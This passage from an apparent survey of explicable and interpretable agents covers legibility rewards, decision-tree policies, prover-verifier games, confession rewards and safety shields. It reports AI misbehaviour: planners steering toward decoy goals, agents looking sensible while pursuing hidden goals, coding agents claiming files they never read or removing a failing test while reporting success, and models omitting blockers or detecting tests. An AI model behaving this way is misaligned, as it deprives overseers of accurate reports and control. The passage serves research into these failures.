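In the cliff world, the agent can safely walk along the edge, but the observer thinks it might slip. Without discounting, the edge route earns 94 and the widest detour earns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ near 90/94, or about 0.96. The resulting routes kept away from the edge, though not as far as the observer expected. In a second game, the agent collected gold coins in a cave with a monster. The optimal agent took both coins and stayed close to the monster, while the observer expected it to keep its distance and take only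 one. With δ = 0.9, it took both coins by a longer and more cautious route.

The team also ran the method on a real robot that fetched a napkin. The user expected the robot to put it beside her plate, but a vase of water stood in the way of its arm. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, out of her reach. With the limit δ set to 0.85, it drove round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. Lowering the limit to 0.80 allowed it to move the vase first, although its model gave each attempt a 5% chance of tipping the vase over, which was the accident the method was meant to prevent.

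This happened because the limit applies to the total return, and safety is only one part of that. In the hospital, contaminated entry earns only 4/5 of the return from washing first, so δ = 0.95 rules it out. If the designer raised the delivery reward from 10 to 100, the ratio would be 94/95, and the same δ would allow it. The formula also fails when the best return is negative. For a ward 12 steps away, the best return is −2, and 95% of that is −1.9, which no policy can reach.

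*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) deals with the first problem by setting separate limits on safety costs and on lost task reward. Its method learns by trial and error and aims to reduce risk during and after training. However, it limits only the expected safety cost, so rare disasters are still possible. Both methods also need a model of the observer in advance. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers wrote that model themselves and reported no ratings from people who watched the results.

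### Policies small enough to read

Another approach makes the policy itself simple, without involving an observer. The policy can be a decision tree, like the reward trees described earlier but with an action at each end point. If the tree is small, a person can follow its questions from top to bottom.

Tree regularisation, which Mike Wu and colleagues introduced for medical prediction in 2018, trains a neural network to behave in a way that such a tree can imitate. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

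loss = prediction error + λ · (average number of questions)

The method repeatedly fits a decision tree to the network's outputs and counts how many tests a typical input passes through. Because this count changes in jumps, a second network learns a smooth estimate of it, which training can then reduce.

Related methods in reinforcement learning put the pressure on the tree. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) copies a trained network into a tree by minimising:

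Σ [−A(s, tree's action) + α · (1 if tree and network disagree)]

The advantage, A, measures how good the tree's action is compared with the network's usual behaviour. Plain imitation counts every disagreement equally, while this term gives more weight to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. The term worked on its own only for large trees, so the method also keeps the penalty for disagreement.

In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) train a decision tree directly, without a neural network. The tree starts small and adds a question only if doing so would raise the policy's expected return by enough. In a simulated environment, the trees were smaller than those of older methods and performed as well or better. Designers can adjust the method to favour smaller trees or higher rewards. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024)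 also trains trees directly, and found that small ones sometimes matched neural networks on standard control tasks. Its method needs large batches of experience, and it can settle on a tree that no small change would improve, even though a better tree exists.

A threshold on reward can remove a safety rule. For the hospital robot, checking "contaminated?" raises the return by 1 on trips that start in isolation. If one trip in ten starts there, the average gain is 0.1, and any higher threshold leaves the question out of the tree. The policy is then short and readable, but it sends contaminated robots into the ward. Raising the penalty for contaminated entry from 5 to 50 increases the average gain to 4.6, which would probably keep the question in. An inspector can see that the question is missing from a tree, which she couldn't do with a neural network. Researchers have also developed efficient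 ways to verify the safety of tree policies.

Tree size is a proxy for how well people understand the agent's behaviour, as is the number of rewarded states in EXPRD. A small tree helps an engineer who can look at it more than a nurse who sees only the robot. The nurse may find even a simple policy surprising if it differs from the one she had imagined.

### Looking sensible

An agent rewarded for understandable behaviour may learn to look sensible instead of being sensible. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can be perfectly explicable while it pursues a goal the observer doesn't know about, as long as it also achieves the goal she expects. The 2016 work on distance from expected behaviour already mentioned the extreme case, a robot that deceives people by conforming to their mistaken expectations.

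The mathematics used to make motion legible can equally make it deceptive. Dragan made this extension in her thesis, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) shows the result. The formula is the same except that the planner maximises the observer's belief in a decoy goal instead of the real one, so the path heads for the decoy before it curves towards the real goal.

An agent can mislead people without aiming to. The EPS car braked first because people wrongly believed that brakes work well on sleet. Viewers liked this behaviour, but it gave them no reason to drop the false belief, which could endanger them when they drive their own cars. The reward also covers only what the observer can see, so a hospital robot that earns it in the corridors has no incentive to behave the same way in an empty basement.

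Gong and Zhang reply that the task reward stays in the sum and protects essentials such as safety, whatever people expect. As the contaminated entry showed, this works only if λ is small enough. A separate limit on real costs is a stronger safeguard, because the agent cannot make up for exceeding it by looking reassuring. The limit still doesn't ensure honesty, since a robot can stay within it and leave the nurse with a false idea of what it is doing.

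A legibility reward is highest when the observer correctly identifies the agent's goal, provided the goal in the formula is the one the agent really pursues. A planner pursues that goal because the designer specified it. A trained agent may have learned a different habit, such as passing the basin on every trip, and the formula would still reward it for appearing to have the designer's goal. Testers can check for this by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without an observer, in addition to the earlier test of sending the robot to the ward without a visit to isolation.

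Sometimes it is better to change what the observer believes than to fit the agent's behaviour to those beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot explains itself when no available plan would make sense to the person watching. Gong and Zhang likewise want a system that tells users why it overrode their preferences. If the ward nurse learns that the robot has come from isolation, she will expect it to wash, so washing will be both safe and explicable.

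## What happens when a language model is rewarded for explaining itself?

If a robot stores its decisions as a table of values, an engineer must write any message that tells the ward nurse it has come from isolation. Language models already produce text, and developers now use them as agents that plan tasks, operate software and write code. Suppose the hospital uses one to dispatch its robots. Before each command, the model writes some reasoning, such as "Robot 3 left isolation at 10:40 and has not washed since, so it should go to the basin before the ward."

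A language model gives its reasons in words, so a person or a second model can read and grade them, and the designer does not need a model of the nurse's beliefs. This makes its explanations look easier to reward than those of an agent in a corridor, but a high grade may have little to do with how the language model reached its decision.

### How training changes the reasoning

For a language model, the state is all the text so far, including the robot's log, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The text also serves as memory, so a reward can depend on whether a wash followed an isolation visit, with no need for a reward machine. The reward usually comes once, at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

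A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. Each answer's advantage is:

A = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the dispatcher writes four plans for one delivery and only the first is acceptable. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first plan has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first plan more likely and every token of the others less likely. Within each plan, reasoning tokens get the same advantage as command tokens, so a sentence that had no effect on the decision gets as much credit as the one that determined it.

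The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of them, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and switched between languages, although no reward encouraged either change.

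### What a grader can see

A grader might want several things from the dispatcher's sentence about Robot 3, and they call for different evidence.

| Property | In the example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The nurse can follow the sentence | The text |
| Convincing | She accepts it as a reason to wait | The text and a reader's reaction |
| Accurate | Robot 3 did leave isolation at 10:40 and has not washed | The text and the log |
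| Faithful | The isolation visit is why the model ordered the wash | The model's decisions in altered cases |

An engineer can easily repeat the earlier test of faithfulness, a trip without a visit to isolation, by deleting the visit from the log and running the model again. She can also keep the log and edit the reasoning, changing "has not washed" to "has washed". If the command stays the same, the model was not relying on that sentence, though it may still have relied on the log. Each test covers only one reason in one situation, and both need extra runs of the model, so a grader who reads a single answer can't do either.

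A rubric like the one for the child's fever has the same limit, since it can reward a model for mentioning the isolation visit but not for acting on it. Rewarding reasons that look good can therefore change the reasons a model gives without changing its behaviour.

### Solutions that a reader can check

One response is to ask only that a solution let a reader catch mistakes, even if it isn't faithful to how the model found the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call this property legibility, but "checkability" is clearer here because roboticists such as Dragan use "legibility" for movement that reveals a goal. Kirchner and colleagues contrast it with explainability, which describes the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct. They argue that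 correctness matters more when the stakes are high.

Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged the starting model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

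The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier also accepts. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
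2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to do well in both roles against the new verifier.

The sneaky role gives the verifier persuasive mistakes to learn from. Without it, the only errors in the verifier's training data would be those a model makes when it is trained to answer correctly.

The prover's reward starts from the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions. If the result is positive, the prover earns that amount when the solution fits its role and loses it otherwise. If the result is zero or below, the prover gets −1 in either case. For a batch of three solutions, the rewards might be:

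| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and persuasive | +0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Wrong but fairly persuasive | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct but unpersuasive | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses more reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores low than for a wrong one that it scores high. This seems perverse, and Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. A solution that fitted the prover's role earned the verifier's score, and any other solution got −2, but training went worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about the mathematics.

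In theory, the game can produce a perfectly checkable system, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two conditions. The helpful prover's solutions are always correct and always accepted, and no sneaky prover of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. They proved that such a system exists if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof allows a prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, which a real language model is not, and it does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

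The game worked fairly well in practice. By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the starting model's. The prover solved considerably more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss in correctness a "legibility tax".

The team also tested whether the verifier could be fooled by training separate provers only to get a high score from it. Against early verifiers a thousandth of their size, measured by training compute, these provers learned to write convincing solutions, fewer than 20% of which were correct. Verifiers of this size remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Verifiers ten times larger withstood every attack after the initial round, within the 8,000 training steps the team allowed.

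The verifier's size also affected training. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they do not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

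Most encouragingly, as solutions became easier for a small model to check, they also became easier for people to check. But the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot as training went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers, and models have moved far beyond grade-school maths. *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 OpenAI launch page, gives a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The accuracy lost by training for checkability in 2024 is a poor guide to how much such a model would lose.

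### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek chose a narrower target, language consistency, after its R1-Zero model mixed languages in its reasoning. The next model, R1, received a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. If the user wrote in English and 150 of 200 words are in English, this reward is 0.75. DeepSeek added it to the reward for a correct answer.

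If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language earns the same total reward, 1, as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English. A correct answer with mixed-language reasoning earns more than either, so the rewards encourage both correct answers and reasoning in English, but the tie shows that even this modest language reward competes with getting the answer right.

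To measure how much the language reward reduced performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without it. The language of the reasoning stayed stable with the reward but drifted further from the target language during training without it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer output they can read.

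*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) examined GRPO training in several languages and found that reasoning drifts back to whichever language dominated the model's original training data. Performance fell severely in languages with little training data. A nurse who works in one of these languages may therefore find the dispatcher's reasoning switching to English, even if she writes to it only in her own language.

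A reward based on counting words is hard to get wrong, but it measures very little. A paragraph of fluent English earns the full reward even if it gives a false reason for a decision. Graders that measure more are easier to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* also shows a training run in which the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming-contest problems.

### What agents report about their own work

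Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns accuracy, because agents now do long tasks and then report on them. An evaluator can compare the report with the transcript, the full record of what the agent did. This tests whether the events the agent describes took place, but not whether its stated reasons produced its decisions.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text with planted defects, across five scenarios. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent failed to open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of these incomplete runs, or a little over half of all runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

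All 12 models wrote misleading reports. In runs with such a report, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. When agents could hand parts of the work to subagents, they covered more files, but their reports were still misleading.

Severe cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The two figures measure different things, because Zhang counted only severe cases, while Smyth and colleagues chose tasks in which cutting corners was tempting and easy to detect.

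In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to update a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its report to the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. A grader who saw only the report would have had no reason to object.

OpenAI's recent models have improved on some measures of this kind and worsened on others. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the launch page, Astra is also about a third as likely to misstate its own capabilities. In its safety overview, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the data in its first stage of training to the grading during reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the results do not show how much the grading contributed.

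The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

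Omissions are hard to grade. Suppose the dispatcher reports that it sent Robot 3 to the ward by the usual route, but leaves out that a jammed fire door stopped the robot halfway. The report is readable and convincing, and a grader who checks each sentence against the log will find no error. To mark the report down, the grader has to notice that it doesn't mention the door.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces these omissions. This suggests that the models can often identify the obstacle and report it when a developer asks them to. But the instructions are part of Codex, not the models, so a hospital that built its dispatcher on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to write and test its own.

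The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less reassured by the unchanged scores on the other tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score on the same tests means that developers are losing ground. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested gives this some support. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the failure he describes is the main risk in grading a model's explanations.

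### A separate reward for honesty

An agent that earns a single reward for looking successful has a motive to hide its failures. Suppose the dispatcher has failed at part of a task, and its report earns 1 if the grader believes that everything went well, 0.2 if it admits the failure and 0 if the grader catches a false claim. If the grader catches false claims with probability q, a false claim is worth 1 − q on average. Admitting the failure pays only if

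0.2 > 1 − q

so the grader has to catch more than 80% of false claims before honesty is the better policy.

In OpenAI's "confessions" method, the model reports on its own conduct separately from its answer, and the report gets its own reward. Suppose the dispatcher's confession earns 1 if the grader judges it accurate and 0 otherwise, without affecting the task reward. A false confession still earns 1 − q on average, where q is the chance that the grader catches it, but a true one now earns 1, so a true confession earns more even if q is small. If the grader also wrongly rejects one true confession in ten, a true confession earns more on average as long as q is above 10%.

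The argument depends on keeping the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the task. Safe RLHF also splits one score in two, but it then combines them so that harm counts against helpfulness. If a developer lowered the task reward when a model confessed to a failure, the model would again have a reason to hide its failures. But when the rewards are separate, a confession does nothing to discourage the failure it describes. A dispatcher that sends a contaminated robot into the ward and then confesses keeps any reward it earned for the delivery, so the hygiene rule still needs its own penalty or constraint.

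Confessions about actions are also easier to grade than confessions about reasons. The log can show whether the dispatcher sent Robot 3 past the basin, but not why. A model that has no accurate record of its own reasons may give a sincere but wrong account of them. To check that account, the grader would again have to rerun the model with an altered log.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Some researchers would rather not grade the reasoning at all. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, arguing that it is useful as evidence only if the model has no incentive to make it look good. If a grader had penalised the agent in Zhang's example for mentioning the removed test in its reasoning, the easiest way for the agent to avoid the penalty would have been to stop mentioning it.

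Others want to leave the reasoning unconstrained for the sake of performance. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by reasoning in whatever way works best, then writing a separate, checkable solution for the reader. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* asks whether a model could reason in any language, or in computer code, and have the result translated for the user. It also gives the main counterargument, that being able to read and question the reasoning gives users confidence and helps explain the answer.

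A model's reasoning can change during training even when it is not graded. R1-Zero came to mix languages in its reasoning, although its rewards did not require this, and Kirchner and colleagues' prover became unintelligible when it was rewarded only for its final answers. A more capable model may also write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves a reader less reasoning to examine.

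The two policies are compatible, since a developer can leave the reasoning ungraded and reward an honest report at the end. They even support each other, because the grader can compare the ungraded reasoning with the report. That works only while someone can still read the reasoning, which is the best argument for an exception like DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language. Such a reward does put pressure on the reasoning, but on its wording rather than on what the agent admits. An agent that removed a test gets the same language reward whether or not its English reasoning mentions the removal.

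## Is it better to build the requirements in or add them afterwards?

An agent learns from a penalty only after the harm has happened. Suppose the hospital robot learns in the building with Q-learning and picks a random action 10% of the time to keep exploring. With four actions available, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly entering the ward each time it stands at the door contaminated, no matter how well it has learned the penalty. Over 400 such moments, it would enter contaminated about ten times. A constraint has the same weakness, because its multiplier rises only after violations.

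A shield prevents these entries by blocking the action. It can work from the first step of training, and using it doesn't require understanding the agent's neural network. Adding explanations after training is also attractive because it leaves the policy unchanged, so task performance doesn't suffer. By contrast, Gong and Zhang's explicable agent earned slightly less reward in most tests, and Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness.

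### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training starts. They need a rule in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the environment might do after each action. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule. For the hygiene rule, a floor plan that marks the ward, the basin and the isolation room would do. A program then takes four steps:

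1. It turns the rule into a state machine, much like a reward machine without the rewards.
2. It combines this machine with the abstraction to form a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the abstraction allows, and the agent replies with an action.
3. It finds the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The program starts with every state that is not a violation and removes those where some move by the environment leaves the agent no action that stays inside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes.
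4. It allows an action only if the action leads to a state in the winning region.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds its shields from the same kind of game.

Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a water tank shows how the game accounts for future steps. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. Neither limit appears in the rule; the program derived both in under a second from a game with 602 states.

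A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. If it replaces the choice, the designer must decide what the agent learns from the rejected action. Suppose the contaminated robot at the ward door chooses to enter, and the shield sends it towards the basin instead. If the robot credits "enter" with what the replacement earned, entering and washing are both worth 5, and a robot without its shield would have no reason to prefer washing. Subtracting 1 for each replacement lowers "enter" to 4. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay on after training either way, because even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy makes no unsafe choices.

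The shield provably blocks only actions that would risk a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the agent can observe the shield's memory state.

In tests, a simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world, a shielded agent reached the top score, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never did. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the score.

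### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The game counts any other behavior as a win for the agent, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. A shield built from a floor plan that omits the ward's back door would let a contaminated robot through that door. A faulty detector can also give a shield wrong information, just as it can with a reward machine.

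This kind of shield also enforces only rules about what must never happen, so a contaminated robot that waits outside the ward forever satisfies them.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the method's main drawback is that it needs a model, but argue that some approximate model is unavoidable. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, object that the agent has to observe the entire environment to construct the game. This objection seems too strong for a rule like the hospital's, which needs only a coarse model, but it is fair for places that nobody has mapped.

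Their alternative is based on how trainee helicopter pilots learn: they lift off slightly, land at once, and hover longer as their skill grows. The agent begins with limited knowledge of its own movements and a view of its immediate surroundings. It explores only within a "safe padding" of actions that it predicts to be safe, and the padding expands as its predictions improve. A state machine turns the task rule into rewards, so the method builds in the task and adds the protection separately. Early in training, however, the agent's initial knowledge limits how well the padding can protect it.

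### Agents that come to rely on their filter

A run-time assurance filter monitors a controller's actions and replaces unsafe ones. An agent that trains with this filter may never learn to act safely without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

The agents either balanced a pendulum or steered one spacecraft towards another, in two or three dimensions. To dock, the craft had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to about 0.24 at 20 metres. The team trained each set-up with ten random seeds, then tested every agent with the filter on and off.

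Dependence was clearest in two-dimensional docking. Agents docked in 92% of tests with a filter that simulated where a backup controller would take the craft, but in only 34% without it. Agents that also received a small penalty for each intervention docked in 73% of tests with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, penalised agents did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%). Results varied widely between random seeds, so chance partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent.

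A filter that instead checked the craft against a predefined set of safe states gave these results in two dimensions, using the learning algorithm PPO:

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| Penalty only | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter only | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter and penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
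| Filter, with its replacements recorded as the agent's own actions | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with only a filter docked almost as well when it was turned off, but they broke a speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. With the filter on, it overrode them on 242 of 349 steps. They had learned to fly too fast, and the filter slowed them down. Agents trained with a penalty broke a limit about once per run, whether or not they had also trained with a filter.

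Agents performed worst when the filter's replacements were recorded as the agents' own actions. Agents trained this way also lost control of the pendulum after an average of 65 steps out of 200 when the filter was off. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the frequent corrections near the safety limits kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues rank the penalty without a filter first, but they recommend the filter with a penalty when the agent must be safe during training. They conclude that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration. They base their ranking on performance with the filter off, which favours agents that have learned the rule themselves, and they give no credit for violations that a filter prevented during training. A designer who will always keep the filter on has less reason to follow their ranking.

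The results also depended on the learning algorithm. PPO often did better with a filter and a penalty than with a penalty alone. SAC, which explores more, docked in under 6% of tests in the set-up shown in the table, regardless of how it was trained. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to reward values chosen with PPO in mind.

They also give a reason to distrust earlier comparisons that favoured safe methods. When they reran published code, they found that some studies had given the safe agents easier starting positions, tuned only the safe method's settings, or made the ordinary agents learn to recover from crashes. Once they corrected for these problems, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

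*Learning When to Act* (2026) treats the shield as more important. Its agents choose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the shield and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. The paper concludes that a reward for stability cannot replace the shield, but the experiment removed the shield and the penalty together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. This shield stays on after training, so the agents can depend on it without harm as long as it works.

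### Adding a rule to an agent that can still learn

A designer can also give an existing agent a new rule and let it learn again. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) call this a restraining bolt, after a device in science fiction. The agent and the authority that imposes the rule observe the world differently. The hospital robot might sense its position and load, while an infection-control team has sensors on the basin and the isolation room. The team writes its rule in a temporal logic for finite runs and attaches a reward, which the robot receives in addition to its task reward. A state machine follows the team's sensors, and the robot needs to see only the machine's state.

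The infection-control team therefore doesn't have to understand the robot's software and could attach the same bolt to another manufacturer's robot. But De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that the agent will conform "as much as possible". A restraining bolt influences the agent through reward and doesn't block any actions, so the agent can still break the rule while it learns, and will keep breaking it if the attached reward is too small.

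People can sometimes recognise bad behaviour before they can state the rule it breaks. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) start with a trained agent and label some of its actions as desirable or undesirable. From these labels they build a decision tree that classifies any action in any state. An engineer can read the tree to see what went wrong and correct it if necessary. The agent then trains again with a modified reward. Whenever the tree classifies an action as undesirable, the method multiplies a positive reward by a number α between 0 and 1, or divides a negative reward by α.

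If the hospital's reward had no hygiene penalty, a contaminated robot at the ward door would earn 9 for entering and 5 for washing first. With α = 0.6, entering still earns 5.4, so the robot enters. Any α below 5/9 (about 0.56) makes washing the better choice.

Carmel and Katz tried the method on the game Snake, a set of traffic lights, and Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over a network.

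| System | Undesirable behaviour | Reduction | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Sends less data although the network is clear | 60% | None, or a gain | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Give green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 89% | Gain | 11% |
| Snake | Turns away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | 1.5% loss | 1% |

These reductions are large and the drawbacks small, but the experiments did not test the method's intended use, in which an expert labels bad actions by instinct. Carmel and Katz instead picked out the bad actions with criteria they could already state. For Aurora, they looked for low latency and ten recent sending ratios all below 1.2. The tree then produced thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, so it recovered a rule they already had. Labels based on instinct would be less consistent, and the tree might be less accurate.

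The tree also evaluates each action using only the current state, so it could learn the hygiene rule only if that state included contamination. Carmel and Katz hope to extend the method to whole sequences.

Carmel and Katz compared their method with VIPER, which copies a trained policy into a decision tree afterwards. For the traffic lights, VIPER's tree earned slightly more reward but behaved badly more often. It had 3,139 nodes, against 511 for theirs, and they found theirs easier to interpret. They made that judgment themselves, though, and plan a blind trial with other readers. Their tree also covers only one kind of mistake, rather than every decision of the policy as VIPER's does, so an engineer cannot use it to find out why the retrained lights turned green for a particular lane.

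### Shields that act on reasons

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) adds a component that learns its rules from correction. A simulated robot delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into a river and others may fall in by accident. The component stores reasons that link facts to obligations. If someone is on the bridge, the robot must not push them, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. The component also stores which obligation comes first when the robot cannot meet both. When the robot gets a case wrong, a judge names the reason it missed, and the component adds that reason.

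A shield enforces the ban on pushing people. A neural network trained by reward handles the duty to rescue, because a shield can only block or replace single actions and a rescue takes a series of them. The hospital's rule can be split the same way, with a shield to keep a contaminated robot out of the ward and a trained washing skill to get it from the door to the basin.

This design also helps the robot explain its actions faithfully. If its screen shows "person in the water" as the reason for turning round, that reason is the stored fact that activated the rescue network. But the network's choice of route remains as opaque as any other policy's.

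The judge's feedback has the same drawback as a penalty, since the robot learns about rescue only after it has ignored someone drowning. The experiments used a rule-based program as the judge, so they do not show how well the component would learn from people who disagree. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A robot using it might treat a small risk of knocking someone into the river the same as a near certainty.

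### Explaining a finished agent

An explanation added after training may misdescribe the policy. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Their method uses observations of a finished agent to train two estimates for each state and action, one of future task reward and one of future safety cost. It then groups similar states into a graph that shows each group's estimated reward and risk, with arrows for what the agent tends to do next. Reward decomposition, by contrast, shows the values that the agent itself used to choose its actions.

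The test agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forced them to take bad actions. Over about 2,000 steps, the graph predicted 63% of an ordinary agent's actions without attacks and 43% with them. For three agents with added safety methods, it predicted only 32% to 34%. The introduction to *xSRL* reports an error in estimated risk of less than 33.5%, but in the paper's detailed results the error is that low in only one of the five cases and ranges from 43% to 63% in the other four.

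Shefin and colleagues also asked 270 people what an agent would do when the risk was high, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would succeed. Participants then chose the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for the three safety methods.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
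| Estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph helped more than the estimates. Adding estimates to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents and raised the score for protected ones by less than four points, which could easily be chance with 90 people in each group. People answered most questions about protected agents correctly, although the graph predicted only a third of those agents' actions. These results are compatible because the questions were about general tendencies, but such a graph is too inaccurate to predict an agent's next action.

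The study provides some evidence on whether added safety is easier to understand than built-in safety. With the full explanation, people answered 81% and 79% of questions correctly for the two agents with a separate safety policy, and 72% for the agent that learned the task and safety together. The agents differed in other ways too, so the separate policy may not be the cause of the higher scores. With the graph alone, people answered just 40% correctly for one of the agents with a separate policy. That figure may be an error, because the average in the table would require about 68%.

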